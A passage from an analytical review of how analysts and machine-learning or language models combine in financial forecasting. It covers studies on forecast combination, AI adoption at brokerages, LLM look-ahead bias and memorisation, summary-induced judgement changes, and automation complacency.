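*Forecast combinations* (Wang, Hyndman and colleagues, 2022) reviews half a century of forecasting research and concludes that simple ways of combining forecasts are hard to beat. In the M4 competition, a large contest between forecasting methods, an equally weighted combination came third for yearly data. A compromise is to weight each forecast by its accuracy and ignore the correlation, as in the pump analyst's $2.16. Here that gives an error of 3.81 cents and loses almost no accuracy.

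Neither the plain average nor the accuracy-weighted one helps when the analyst's and the model's errors are too highly correlated. At a correlation of 0.8, the plain average has an error of 4.27 cents and the weighted one 4.17, and the firm would do better to use the model alone. Wang and colleagues likewise warn that combining forecasts is unlikely to help when they rest on the same or highly overlapping information. A firm may not be able to measure the correlation precisely, but it can check two years of results to see how often the analyst and the model were both too high or both too low.

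### How much analysts added to a machine

Cao and colleagues ran a test of this kind on forecasts of share prices a year ahead. They chose prices over earnings because managers can nudge reported earnings towards what analysts expect but have much less control over the share price. The sample in their 2022 draft contained 948,054 price forecasts from 11,341 analysts at 820 brokerages.

For each analyst forecast from 2001 to 2018, the researchers had a model forecast the same stock on the same date. The model used public information up to the day before: past prices and returns, accounting figures, measures of industry competition, economic data such as interest rates and the oil price, and the tone of the company's official filings. The researchers deliberately left out the analysts' forecasts. They trained the model on the previous three years, and went further back if those years included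 a falling market, so that the data covered a whole business cycle. The final version combined a random forest, boosted trees and a neural network designed for sequences. The researchers judged the model against the analyst by which forecast was closer to the actual price.

*Why Man + Machine Adds Up to Better Stock Picks* (2024), a Maryland Smith Research article from Cao's university about the published study, reports that the machine beat the analysts 54.5 per cent of the time. The 2022 draft gave a figure of 55.9 per cent. The researchers also used machine learning to predict each analyst's bias and remove it, which raised the analysts' share of wins only from 45.5 to 46.5 per cent. On these figures, bias explains about a fifth of the machine's lead. This estimate is fragile, because the 2022 draft attributed 69 per cent of the lead to bias.

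The researchers then added the analysts' forecasts to the machine's inputs. IR Impact's *From man versus machine to man plus machine* (2023), an article by the researchers, reports that the combination beat 57.8 per cent of analysts' forecasts, about three percentage points more than the machine alone. It also beat the machine-only forecast 54.8 per cent of the time, according to the investment firm Alpha Architect's summary of the published study. These percentages show only how often one forecast was closer to the actual price than another, so being closer by a cent counts as much as being closer by $20.

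Combining analysts with the machine made a larger difference to the worst mistakes. In the 2022 draft, an error is extreme if it exceeds 90 per cent of the errors that analysts made on the same company in the previous three years. In the published results, the combination avoided about 90 per cent of the analysts' extreme errors and 40 per cent of the machine's. Both figures somewhat overstate the benefit, because a second forecaster will usually be closer on the cases where the first did worst, even if the two are equally good overall. The combination could also make new extreme errors, although the draft describes these as minimal. The 40 per cent figure is more relevant to a firm that already owns a machine, because it reflects what the analysts add.

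Analysts did better than the machine on smaller companies whose shares trade less often, on companies with many intangible assets, and on companies in financial distress or in fast-changing industries. A software company's main asset, for example, may be its team of forty engineers. If half of them are about to leave, an analyst who talks to people in the industry may hear about it while the accounts still show the usual research spending. Distress is hard for the machine to predict because few companies come close to failure in any short training period, and those that do may have little in common with the next company to get into trouble.

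The machine did best on companies that publish a great deal. Even for those companies, according to the draft, the analysts' forecasts added as much to the combined forecast as they did for others, as expected mathematically when the less accurate forecaster makes different mistakes. More and better data may not favour the machine. Ye compared analysts with algorithms across countries and studied the adoption of international accounting standards, which make companies' accounts more structured and easier to compare. After adoption, the machine beat the analysts in a smaller share of cases. Ye suggests that analysts are better than algorithms at drawing soft information out of richer accounts.

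In the study by Cao and colleagues, analysts published their forecasts without seeing the machine's, and an algorithm later decided how much weight to give them. The analysts therefore could not copy the machine's forecast or dismiss it because they disliked it. The result is best read as an estimate of what a firm could gain by collecting independent forecasts and combining them by computer. It provides little evidence about how well a person would combine them using their own judgment, which researchers have tested more directly in experiments with lenders.

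The study also includes evidence closer to analysts' ordinary work. During the sample period, vendors began selling data such as satellite images of shops' car parks, which indicate how many customers are visiting. Once such data became available for a company, the analysts who covered it improved relative to the researchers' model, mostly at brokerages that had hired people with AI skills. These analysts may have learned to work well with machine-processed data. But the study's draft does not list such images among the model's inputs, so some of the improvement may have come from information the model lacked.

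### Brokerages that invest in AI

Two studies compare analysts whose employers have invested heavily in AI with analysts whose employers have not. One of them, *AI-powered Analysts* by Kimbrough, Subasi and Yang, found that earnings forecasts were more accurate at brokerages with greater AI integration. The benefit was larger for analysts with less experience of the company they were covering, and for companies whose disclosures were easier to read. The paper attributes much of the improvement to reduced optimism and decision fatigue, which is the decline in an analyst's accuracy as she issues one forecast after another on the same day.

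For *Beyond Automation* (2026), Shanthikumar and Yoo interviewed analysts and then tested the explanation the interviews suggested, which was that AI speeds up the processing of public information and analysts spend the time saved on information that is not public. Analysts at banks that invested in AI did publish forecasts sooner after companies filed their annual reports, particularly once American filings carried labels that let computers read the figures directly. Consistent with the second part of the explanation, AI investment was also associated with greater participation in earnings calls, coverage of new companies and industries, and better and bolder forecasts. The improvements in forecast quality and boldness were strongest where private information mattered most and analysts could get it.

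A bold forecast is, roughly, one that differs noticeably from what other analysts expect. If AI had mainly encouraged analysts to copy the same outputs, their forecasts should have become more similar. The finding is therefore encouraging about both accuracy and the correlation between errors, although analysts can also differ from their competitors by copying a model that those competitors don't have.

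The two studies disagree a little about who benefits. In one, gains were larger for analysts who knew a company less well, which suggests that AI makes up for missing knowledge. In the other, gains were larger where private information matters, which suggests that AI frees analysts to use knowledge they have or can get. Both could be true, since a newcomer can catch up on the accounts faster and then start calling suppliers, but a firm deciding which analysts to equip first would draw different conclusions from the two papers.

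Cause and effect are harder to establish. A brokerage that can afford a large AI team can probably also afford better analysts, more data and better access to company managers. Its analysts may also change after it adopts AI, so a before-and-after comparison may compare different groups of people. Grennan and Michaely found that analysts whose stocks were more exposed to big data moved their effort towards soft skills, much as Shanthikumar and Yoo describe. But they also found that some dropped those stocks or left the profession, and that highly accurate analysts were disproportionately likely to leave.

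Shanthikumar and Yoo partly address this by examining a single launch. In October 2024 Morgan Stanley (2024) announced AskResearchGPT, an assistant that finds and summarises material in the bank's own research, which runs to more than 70,000 reports a year. The results around the launch were consistent with their main findings. A launch has a definite date, unlike a gradual build-up of spending, but the evidence comes from only one bank. A tool that searches old reports also mostly saves time, so studying its launch cannot establish how analysts respond to a forecast they could copy.

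### Italy's ban on ChatGPT

Italy provided a better natural experiment in the spring of 2023, when its data protection authority had ChatGPT blocked for about a month. Analysts in Italy all lost the tool at the same time, for reasons unrelated to their skill, their employer's budget or the companies they covered. In *The impact of generative AI on information processing*, Bertomeu, Liu, Liu and Ni (2025) examined how the accuracy of domestic analysts changed during the ban. According to Xue and colleagues' summary of the paper, access to ChatGPT improved forecasts.

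The ban is stronger evidence of cause and effect than a comparison of rich and poor brokerages, because the authority did not choose which analysts would lose access. But some analysts may have reached ChatGPT through a foreign connection, which would make the measured effect too small. Others had presumably built the tool into their routines and had to rearrange their work at short notice. They may have done worse for a month than analysts who never had it, so the ban may overstate how much ChatGPT had helped their forecasts.

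### Richer reports and worse forecasts

The main evidence on the other side concerns Mercury, an assistant that FactSet added in December 2023 at no extra cost to subscribers. Xue and colleagues studied reports from 413 teams of analysts at 21 brokerages, comparing those that cited FactSet with those that did not, before and after that date. Anything that happened to all analysts in 2024, such as the spread of ChatGPT, should have affected both groups, so the researchers attribute the difference in how the two groups changed to Mercury.

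The average number of distinct sources in reports citing FactSet rose from 19 to 24, while it changed little in other reports. In the September 2026 version of their study, Xue and colleagues estimate that the FactSet reports drew on 26 per cent more sources, covered 24 per cent more topics and used 21 per cent more methods of analysis, after allowing for differences between analysts, companies and brokerages. The FactSet reports were also more likely to appear within three days of an earnings announcement.

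After Mercury's launch, the forecasts in reports citing FactSet became less accurate. The researchers scored each forecast against those that other analysts had made for the same company in the previous 90 days. If those earlier forecasts have a median error of 12 cents and their errors have a standard deviation of 10 cents, a new forecast that misses by 8 cents scores (12 − 8) ÷ 10, or 0.4. The average score in the sample was 0.435, because revised forecasts tend to be more accurate than older ones. After the launch, reports citing FactSet scored 0.157 lower than expected from the comparison with other reports. In the example, that is about 1.6 cents a share, or more than a third of the usual advantage over older forecasts. Investors also traded less in response to these reports.

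Accuracy fell mainly among analysts with little attention to spare. The researchers split the sample separately by how many companies a team followed, how many people were on it, and whether it revised forecasts for two or more companies on the same day. In each split, accuracy fell significantly in the busier group, and the effect was weak or absent in the other. Even the less busy teams had plenty of work, since a typical team had three people and followed 22 companies.

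Xue and colleagues suggest that the extra material was useful but that people could not process it. They had a language model classify each piece of evidence in a report as pointing to higher or lower earnings. After the launch, the evidence in FactSet reports conflicted more, and reports with more conflicting evidence had less accurate forecasts. An analyst who once had two charts on inventories may now have six, four bad and two good, and still has to publish a single forecast.

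To check whether the evidence itself had got worse, the researchers trained a random forest to forecast earnings from it, the company's accounts and the recent consensus. The model was slightly more accurate than the analysts on average, and its accuracy on FactSet reports did not fall after the launch, even for the busy teams.

This test is clever but has two gaps. The forest's accuracy would also have held steady if it relied mainly on the consensus and last year's earnings, whatever happened to the rest of the report. Xue and colleagues partly address this with a separate test, in which the evidence in FactSet reports predicted later changes in earnings as well as it had before. The second gap is harder to close because they trained the forest on companies from the whole period, including the months after the launch, which they acknowledge may give it information from the future. The forest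 could therefore learn from actual results how to weigh the new, fuller reports, while the analysts were producing such reports for the first time. This advantage may explain its steady accuracy as much as its unlimited attention does.

The study tracks citations of FactSet, not use of Mercury, so it must also have misclassified some reports. Presumably, some analysts who cited FactSet in 2024 were downloading the same share-price charts as in 2022, and some who didn't cite it were using ChatGPT. These errors would usually make the measured effects smaller than the real ones. A more serious possibility is that analysts turned to FactSet for their hardest cases. The scoring method offers some protection, because it compares each analyst with others who forecast the same company. The forest does too, because it should also have been less accurate on harder cases. Reports citing the rival platforms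 Bloomberg, Refinitiv and Capital IQ showed no similar change, so a general shift among users of data platforms is unlikely to explain the results.

These findings are evidence of overload, but only weak evidence of overreliance. At launch, Mercury mainly answered questions about data, drew charts, assembled presentations and analysed portfolios. None of these functions gave analysts an earnings forecast to copy. An analyst could interpret each piece of evidence correctly and still combine the pieces badly. The researchers also looked for signs that analysts were rushing out reports without checking them, and found that accuracy fell no more in the reports published soonest after earnings announcements than in later ones. That is fairly weak evidence of careful checking, since a busy analyst can also neglect to check a report published two weeks later. But the evidence in the reports did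 not become less reliable, as it should have if the problem had mainly been deference to wrong answers.

### Reconciling the findings

Xue and colleagues attribute the difference from the Italian results to what the tools do. ChatGPT in 2023 mostly took over routine work such as summarising, which left analysts more attention for other work. Mercury gave analysts more material to read and reconcile. This explanation fits Shanthikumar and Yoo's finding that analysts who save time on public filings spend it on private information.

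Kimbrough and colleagues found that AI reduces the effect of decision fatigue, whereas Xue and colleagues found the largest losses among teams that revised several forecasts on one day. Both studies are about tired or hurried people, but they found opposite effects. One possible reason is that a brokerage with a serious AI programme also changes how its analysts work, while FactSet subscribers were just given a new assistant in December. FactSet was also more common at smaller brokerages, where analysts probably have fewer colleagues to help them understand the assistant.

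Timing may also matter, because people often use a new tool badly at first. The FactSet data end in October 2024, less than eleven months after the launch, and the company built Mercury into a larger platform the following month. The loss should have shrunk since then if it came from inexperience, but it may have grown if it came from a lack of attention, because newer assistants can produce far more material in the same time. Researchers could check by studying reports from 2025 and 2026.

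The Italian ban is the best evidence that a language model can help analysts forecast, because an outside authority decided who lost access. The FactSet study is weaker evidence of cause and effect, but it shows in more detail what changed in analysts' work, and its central result is plausible. The brokerage studies' results are the easiest to attribute to other causes, though they match the Italian result on accuracy. It seems likely that these tools improve forecasts when they reduce an analyst's workload, and that they can make forecasts worse when they add to it on a busy day.

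An assistant that summarises a long filing might save the pump analyst an hour. If she uses it to ring two of the pump maker's customers, she may learn something that isn't in the model's data, and her errors will have less in common with the model's. If she spends it on twenty more charts drawn from the same public data, her forecast will probably move closer to the model's, and her firm will have less reason to ask for hers.

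## Why a financial forecast can be wrong without looking wrong

A forecast of $2.10 looks the same to the pump analyst whether the model behind it is sound or badly flawed. She would notice at once if a data error turned it into $210. But other faults produce plausible numbers, often with an impressive track record or a well-argued explanation, and she can detect them only by testing the model or asking the vendor the right questions.

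### Overfitting and lucky track records

A vendor building a trading model usually tests many versions on past data, with different inputs, holding periods and cut-offs, and sells the one with the best record. Even if no version has any predictive skill, the best one will look good, because the vendor has picked the version that did best by chance.

Investors often judge a record by its Sharpe ratio, which is the average return above cash divided by its volatility. Suppose a strategy is worthless, so its true average return above cash is zero, and its yearly return has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. A year's return 10 points above cash gives a measured Sharpe ratio of about 1, and a return 10 points below gives about −1, so luck alone gives the one-year ratio a standard deviation of about 1. If a vendor tries 100 such strategies, with unrelated and normally distributed returns,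 the best will have a Sharpe ratio of about 2.5 on average. The chance that at least one exceeds 2 is 1 − 0.977¹⁰⁰, or about 90 per cent.

Over five years, good and bad luck partly cancel. The standard deviation of the measured ratio falls to 1 ÷ √5, or 0.45, so the best of 100 has a measured ratio of about 1.1.

| Worthless strategies tried | Best Sharpe ratio, 1 year of data | 5 years | 30 years |
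|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 1.1 | 0.5 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 1.4 | 0.6 |

By this standard, the Sharpe ratio of 0.77 that Gu, Kelly and Xiu's neural network achieved over 30 years is more impressive than a vendor's 2.5 over one year, although much of the 0.77 came from the rise of the stock market.

The fund analyst who receives the vendor's presentation sees a steadily rising line and a ratio that few real funds match, but she doesn't see the 99 versions the vendor discarded. She can test the strategy on a period that nobody used to choose it, where a worthless strategy's expected ratio is zero. This works only once, because if the vendor adjusts the strategy after a bad result and tries the same period again, that period has become part of the selection. She should also ask how many versions the vendor tried, though 100 variants of one idea offer fewer chances of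 a lucky result than 100 separate ideas, because the variants tend to succeed and fail together.

A single model can overfit too. As Frank and colleagues raised the learning rate of their boosted trees, the forecasts for later years improved at first and then got worse. Analysts can't detect this from a good fit to the training years, because overfitting improves that fit.

A model's record can look impressive only because its task was easy. *A Hybrid LSTM-XGBoost Framework for Multi-Horizon Stock Return Prediction* (2026) describes a model that combines a neural network with boosted trees. It correctly predicted the direction of stock returns a year ahead 97.6 per cent of the time. But the test covered the long bull market after 2010, when nearly every stock in the sample rose over a typical year. Always predicting a rise would have done at least as well at every horizon, including 30 days,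 where the model was right 57.0 per cent of the time. The paper acknowledges this and warns against treating the year-ahead figure as evidence of skill. A sales brochure might omit that warning, so an analyst should compare any accuracy figure with the score of the simplest possible forecast.

### Language models and memorised history

A language model trained on text up to 2023 has already processed the news reports of what happened in 2020. If a vendor tests it on headlines from 2020, the outcomes may already be stored in the model, and dating the inputs carefully can't remove this kind of look-ahead bias.

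Gao, Jiang and Yan (2025), in *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, measured how much a model had memorised. They gave Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta whose training data end in December 2023, only a company's name, its ticker symbol and a date. They then asked whether the share price went up or down that day, with "unknown" as a third option. The combined probability of "up" and "down" is the model's lookahead propensity. In July 2020 the photography company Kodak announced a $765 million government loan to make drug ingredients, and its shares rose by as much as 318 per cent the next day. Without any headline, the model gave "up" a probability of 0.9999. An analyst who tested the model on the Kodak headline could easily mistake its correct prediction for insight.

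The propensity was at least 0.95 for about 23 per cent of company-days between 2012 and 2023. In 2024, after the end of the training data, it stayed close to zero in all 7,806 queries.

To find out whether the memories affected forecasts, the researchers had the model rate 91,357 headlines as good, neutral or bad for the share price. They then fitted a regression:

next-day return = β₁ × rating + β₂ × propensity + β₃ × (rating × propensity)

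A positive β₃ means the ratings predict returns better when the model has memorised more. On average, a rating one step higher was associated with a next-day return 0.21 percentage points higher. A one-standard-deviation increase in the propensity added 0.067 percentage points to that effect, or about a third.

The extra effect disappeared in 2024, as expected if memory was the cause, but this is weak evidence because the propensity was practically zero for every company that year, which left the regression almost nothing to compare. Memorable days also tend to have large price moves, so even a genuine forecast from the headline would go with a larger return on those days. The model's answers without any headline are stronger evidence. They predicted returns on their own, mostly on days with a high propensity, which is hard to explain except through memory.

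Many researchers instruct the model to ignore everything after the forecast date. Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025), in *The Memorization Problem*, tested this with OpenAI's GPT-4o, whose training data end in October 2023. They told it to use nothing from after 2010 and asked whether American economic growth would exceed 2.5 per cent in a given quarter. It was right 97.6 per cent of the time for quarters before 2010 and 98.0 per cent for later quarters covered by its training data. For quarters after its training data end, it was right 40 per cent of the time. That last figure is very rough, because only about nine such quarters had passed when the latest draft appeared, but the near-perfect score after 2010 is strong evidence that the instruction did not work.

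A language model can sometimes recognise a company even when names and dates are hidden. GPT-4o identified the furniture company Ethan Allen, the quarter and the year from an earnings call in which researchers had masked names, numbers, places and dates. It also recognised every masked call by Apple, Meta and Microsoft. Kim, Muhn and Nikolaev relied on hiding names and dates when they tested GPT-4 Turbo on financial statements alone. Those statements contain fewer clues than an earnings call, so the GPT-4o result does not refute their findings, but it makes their additional test on 2022 and 2023 more important.

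Lopez-Lira and colleagues argue more generally that if a model has seen the outcome, a correct forecast could come from skill or memory. A wrong forecast doesn't rule out memory, because the model may be imitating a forecaster who lacks the information. They conclude that only forecasts of outcomes from after the training data ends can measure skill. This standard may be too strict for a firm that only wants to know whether memory distorts a particular test, but it seems right for a firm deciding how much to trust the model next year.

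*Fake Date Tests* (Eliseev and Seleznev, 2026) describes a check that a firm could run in an afternoon to see whether a language model follows an instruction to ignore later information. One prompt gives the date as 15 May 2005, states the current American interest rate, growth and inflation, and asks for the interest rate a year later. It also tells the model to use no other knowledge from after May 2002. A second prompt keeps that limit and the same economic figures but changes the current date to February 2030 and shifts the dates of the figures and the forecast to match. If the model follows the instruction, the change of date should make no difference to its answers. The researchers collected 100 answers to each version for each of 80 quarterly dates between 2005 and 2025, and compared the two sets. All three models they tested (Kimi-K2 Instruct, Qwen3 Instruct and DeepSeek-V3.1) failed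 the test.

One of Kimi-K2's replies to the 2005 prompt forecast a rate of 5.0 per cent. It cited the pace of rate rises in 1994 and 1999 as justification and stated that it used only information available in May 2002. The Federal Reserve did raise the rate to 5 per cent in May 2006. A reader can't tell whether the model derived the number from its argument or recalled it from memory. Failing the test doesn't prove that a model relied on memory, because it might respond to the year 2030 for other reasons. The researchers checked for this by comparing different future dates, and in most cases found smaller differences.

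Historical tests of trading strategies have a related weakness called survivorship bias, which occurs when the data leave out companies that have since failed. According to *MemGuard-Alpha* (2026), in tests using the FINSABER framework, much of the excess return from language-model strategies disappeared after correcting for both survivorship and look-ahead bias.

A newer model does not solve the problem, because its training data end later. The year 2024 is a fair test for Llama-3.3-70B but not for a model trained on text from 2025. The cleanest solution is to record forecasts before anyone knows the outcome, as Pan, Cui and Yang (2026) did in *Can Generative AI Truly Democratize Investment Analysis?* Between May and October 2025, they collected 2,845 forecasts from Gemini Deep Research, a Google tool that searches the web and writes a research report. The forecasts covered the direction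 of stocks in the Nasdaq 100, an index of large companies, over a week, a month or a quarter. Their accuracy was statistically indistinguishable from chance at every horizon, and portfolios based on them did worse than the index.

The forecasts followed the tone and prominence of the sources that the tool had found, but neither tone nor prominence predicted returns. The analyst sees a long report with many sources that mostly agree, but they may agree only because the company has had good press. A fluent report is weak evidence of an accurate forecast, so *Deep FinResearch Bench* (Haque, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2026) scores AI research reports separately on analytical rigour, forecast accuracy and whether the claims can be verified.

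Pan and colleagues' test can rule out the very high accuracy seen in some historical tests, but not a small advantage. Even if the 2,845 forecasts were unrelated, luck would typically move the success rate by about one percentage point. Stocks rise and fall together, so the real uncertainty is larger, and the test could easily have missed a true success rate of 52 per cent. The tool probably ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro, since *FinDeepResearch* (2025) cites a 2025 Google announcement that Deep Research had moved to an experimental version of that model. The result is weak evidence about tools built on the models of late 2026, which need a new test of the same kind.

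### When lenders change their behaviour

A model can pass a properly run out-of-sample test and fail later because the people it describes start to behave differently. In *The failure of models that predict failure*, Rajan, Seru and Vig (2015) studied this problem in American subprime mortgages (home loans to borrowers with weak credit records). Their data cover loans issued from 1997 to 2006 and then securitised, meaning that a bank bundled many loans and sold investors claims on the payments.

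A lender who keeps a loan loses money if the borrower defaults, so she has a reason to ask about job security and upcoming expenses. A lender who sells the loan needs only the facts that investors see, such as the credit score and the loan's size relative to the house's value. As securitisation grew, lenders increasingly based interest rates only on these reported facts. Borrowers with the same credit score therefore became riskier in ways that no dataset recorded.

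In an invented example, 100 applicants have identical credit scores and ask for identical loans. Seventy have secure jobs and a 6 per cent chance of default, while 30 have insecure jobs and a 20 per cent chance. A lender interviews the applicants and turns the 30 away, so a model fitted to her loans predicts a 6 per cent default rate. If a later lender skips the interviews and accepts all 100, the expected default rate is 0.7 × 6 + 0.3 × 20, or 10.2 per cent. The model still predicts 6 per cent because none of its inputs has changed.

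Rajan and colleagues found the same pattern in real loans. A model estimated when securitisation was low underpredicted defaults when it was high, especially among borrowers for whom soft information mattered most. An and colleagues (2012) estimated a model on fixed-rate subprime loans from 2003, and it underpredicted defaults on loans from 2006 by roughly 40 per cent.

Lenders' incentives probably explain a substantial part of that shortfall, because the errors were concentrated among borrowers for whom soft information was important, a pattern that is hard to explain by house prices alone. Rajan told the University of Michigan's *Subprime mortgage crisis* that the models had ignored changes in lenders' incentives to collect soft information. But changes in lenders' behaviour can't explain all of the shortfall. House prices fell across the country after 2006, leaving borrowers stuck who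 could once have sold or refinanced, and default models have also failed in a period when private securitisation barely existed.

Testing the model on a random tenth of the old loans, held back for that purpose, would not have revealed the fault, because the same careful lenders had approved them. A better test is to fit the model to earlier years and check it on later ones. The bank then has to keep comparing predicted and actual defaults for each year's loans. If the model in the example predicts 60 defaults among 1,000 new loans, luck would typically move the count by about 7 or 8, so 102 defaults would be overwhelming evidence of a fault. The bank may have to wait years for those defaults, but missed payments in the first few months give an earlier, though less certain, warning.

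Changing conditions can also make earnings models less accurate. In Frank and colleagues' tests, analysts beat the boosted trees in 10 of the 25 years from 1994 to 2018. Eight of those years (2003 to 2005 and 2009 to 2013) came soon after a stock market crash. The researchers suggest that the crash years in the training data were a poor guide to the recoveries. An average over the whole period does not show this pattern, so a firm should ask for year-by-year results.

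### Biases that models inherit

When a company is doing well and investing heavily, analysts tend to overestimate its future earnings. Frank and colleagues tested for this overreaction by subtracting each forecast from actual earnings and checking whether the difference was related to how much the company was investing at the time of the forecast. If a forecast uses the available information properly, nothing known at the time should predict its error.

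Analysts' errors were predictable from how much a company invested. The coefficient on investment was −0.142, with both earnings and investment measured relative to total assets. For a company with $1 billion of assets, an extra $61 million of investment (one standard deviation) went with earnings about $8.7 million lower relative to the forecast. Forecasts from boosted trees, random forests, neural networks and ordinary linear regressions had the same error to a smaller degree.

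The trees improved on analysts mostly in errors common to the whole market, where the coefficient shrank from −0.040 for analysts to −0.012 for the trees. For errors specific to one company, the trees overreacted about as much as analysts did. The pump analyst is impressed by a new production line, but when a company invests heavily, both her forecast and the model's are likely to be too high. If the two agree, she may wrongly take the agreement as confirmation.

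A model fitted to actual earnings can still inherit a human bias. According to the researchers, this happens because overoptimistic investors and managers influence how much companies invest and earn, so their mistakes are part of the data. In a simulated economy without such biases, linear regression did not overreact. The simulation shows that biased data can cause overreaction, but not that they are the main cause in real markets.

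The overreaction did not depend on any particular set of inputs, so removing the consensus forecast does not eliminate it. Without the consensus, the trees' mean squared error also rose from 1.261 to 1.506, worse than the analysts' own 1.315. Adjusting the algorithm reduced the overreaction but also made the forecasts less accurate.

Whether the bias is acceptable depends on the decision. An analyst who publishes one forecast should probably accept some bias in return for a smaller typical error. A fund that buys whatever the model ranks highest has more reason to worry, because the forecasts will be too high for many booming companies at once. Either can check for the bias by grouping old forecasts according to how much the companies were investing and comparing the average error in each group.

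Language models show a similar bias when they forecast stock returns. Clifton Green and his co-authors studied GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro (Princeton seminar summary, 2026). Lopez-Lira and colleagues report that Green's team found the models extrapolate too much from recent performance, as people do, but judge the uncertainty of their forecasts better than people do.

### Summaries that change the recommendation

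Many firms now use language models in chains, where one model summarises a document and another makes a recommendation from the summary. *When Summaries Distort Decisions* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026), which the investment strategist Klement (2026) highlighted in the blog post *Flippin' heck*, tested such chains. It used 300 management discussions from quarterly filings and 297 earnings-call transcripts, all from large American companies in the first three quarters of fiscal 2025. GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model, cut each document to a fixed number of bullet points, about 4 per cent of its original length. Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite then rated the stock bullish, neutral or bearish, once from the full document and once from the summary.

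Language models can give different answers to the same question, so the researchers also had Gemini read the full documents again. The table shows how often its judgement changed.

| Second reading | Management discussions | Earnings calls |
|---|---|---|
| The full document again | 11.0% | 8.8% |
| A plain summary | 33.0% | 23.9% |
| A summary that had to keep caveats and comparisons | 21.3% | 22.2% |

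With Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 as the judge, plain summaries changed 29.9 and 25.9 per cent of the judgements, so the effect is not limited to Gemini. Klement describes the changes as flips between buy and sell, but the figures also include less alarming moves to and from neutral.

The summaries were mostly true, but they kept the headline results and dropped the qualifications. Facts that put a result in context made up 25 per cent of the management discussions but only 9 per cent of the summaries. When the researchers added the missing context to summaries that had changed the judgement, the original judgement returned in 37 per cent of cases. Adding random or routine facts restored it in 16 to 19 per cent, so the content of the missing facts mattered, not just the added length.

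On one earnings call, for example, managers of the defence company Lockheed Martin described a missile-defence opportunity as fluid and not yet possible to quantify. A summary that mentions the opportunity but not the uncertainty contains no false statement, so an analyst who checks it line by line against the transcript will find nothing wrong.

A summary that changes a model's judgement does not necessarily make it worse, and can improve it if the summary keeps the right facts. The main test compares that judgement with the one the model produces from the full document, not with an expert's opinion or the later share price. The researchers also tried the summaries in a commercial forecasting product, where plain ones made its predictions of stock returns less accurate. Summaries that an AI agent had checked against the original improved the predictions by 8.3 per cent over the full documents,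 measured by the correlation between predicted and actual rankings.

A firm can test its chain by running a sample of full documents through the last step twice and comparing the results with those from summaries. It should also try more than one summarising model, because any two of the four the researchers compared led to different judgements on about a quarter of documents. GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite are inexpensive models, and larger ones may lose less. But firms have reason to use inexpensive ones for bulk summarising, so the result matters in practice.

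Irrelevant material can also change a recommendation. In *When AI Knows but Still Chooses Wrong*, Zheng (2026) had eight OpenAI models, from GPT-4o to GPT-5.4, choose between a bond that always paid $3 and a stock that paid either $10 or −$10. The chance of the stock paying $10 was 75% if it was a good stock and 25% if it was a bad one. If p is the probability that the stock is good, the stock's expected payment is 10p − 5 dollars, which exceeds the bond's $3 only when p is above 0.8.

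Before each choice, the models saw an unrelated picture and described what it brought to mind. Positive pictures made them 16.8 percentage points more likely to choose the stock than negative pictures did. Their stated probability estimates hardly changed and stayed close to the correct values, so an analyst who checked only those estimates would miss the fault. She could find it by checking whether the recommendation follows from the stated probability, or by repeating the request without the irrelevant material.

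In this test, the newer GPT-5 series was less affected than the older models. The experiment also made the models focus on each picture, so a stray image in an ordinary client file probably has a smaller effect.

### Confidence that does not fall

GPT-4 Turbo's forecasts became less accurate after the end of its training data, but the confidence scores that Li and colleagues collected from it were not a reliable sign of this. Part of the decline may have occurred because the earlier forecasts had benefited from later information, which the researchers call a time-traveller's advantage. Whether or not that was the cause, the scores should have fallen when accuracy did.

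The pump analyst's case shows how a steady confidence score can mislead. The model's typical error was half hers, so if their errors were unrelated, its forecast should have had 80 per cent of the weight. If the model's error doubles, its forecast should get only 50 per cent. But if the confidence score on her screen stays the same, she has no reason to change the weight.

GPT was still more accurate than analysts in over a quarter of the company-quarters, according to a summary of Li and colleagues' study by the asset manager Mirova's research centre. The model is therefore worth consulting if an analyst can tell which forecasts to trust. Li and colleagues propose a screen that combines the confidence score with two other signs: the kind of sentences the model selects from the earnings release, and how well its chosen metrics match those that analysts emphasise. Forecasts were more accurate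 when the model selected readable, forward-looking sentences and less accurate when it selected negative ones. The screen should work better than the score alone, but comparing metrics requires analysts who already follow the company, so the screen helps least with companies that few analysts follow.

The instructions in a prompt can also make a model sound more certain than the evidence justifies. *Can AI Make Money in Crypto?* (2026) reproduces the final prompt of the TradingAgents system, which includes the instruction to "be decisive" and choose exactly one of five ratings, from buy to sell.

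Language models can sometimes answer "unknown" when the question allows it, as Llama-3.3-70B did when Gao and colleagues asked about share prices in 2024. That task is easier than judging the reliability of a forecast, and Li and colleagues studied a different model. A firm that wants to use confidence scores should group past forecasts by score and compare the errors in each group, separately for the periods before and after the training data end. If forecasts with a score of 90 miss by as much as those with a score of 60, the firm should remove the score from the screen.

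## How people come to defer to a model, and how to measure it

The pump analyst can end up publishing a model's forecast without deciding to trust it. She may skim the accounts because the forecast is already on her screen, start from that number, and run out of time to check it. The experiments that test these steps separately mostly used students or paid online volunteers, not finance professionals, so they are better evidence of how deference comes about than of how common it is in a bank.

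### Attention and the number on the screen

People who work alongside a reliable machine tend to stop watching it closely, which researchers call complacency. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviewed the experiments and found complacency when people had several tasks at once and their manual work competed with the automated task for attention. Both experts and novices showed it, and simple practice did not eliminate it. The review also concluded that automation bias depends partly on attention. A credit officer who spends her morning on the files a model has flagged has less attention for the bank statements in the other files, which makes errors of both omission and commission more likely.

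When an analyst does open a file, she often sees the model's number before anything else. Anchoring is the tendency to start from a number one has seen and adjust too little. To measure it, a researcher could give two groups of analysts the same file but show one group a forecast of $2.10 and the other $2.50. If the groups then publish $2.20 and $2.44 on average, the 40-cent difference in what they saw has produced a 24-cent difference in their forecasts, or 60 per cent of the gap. Some of that effect is sensible, because a model's forecast carries information, so the test reveals more about anchoring when the number deserves little weight.

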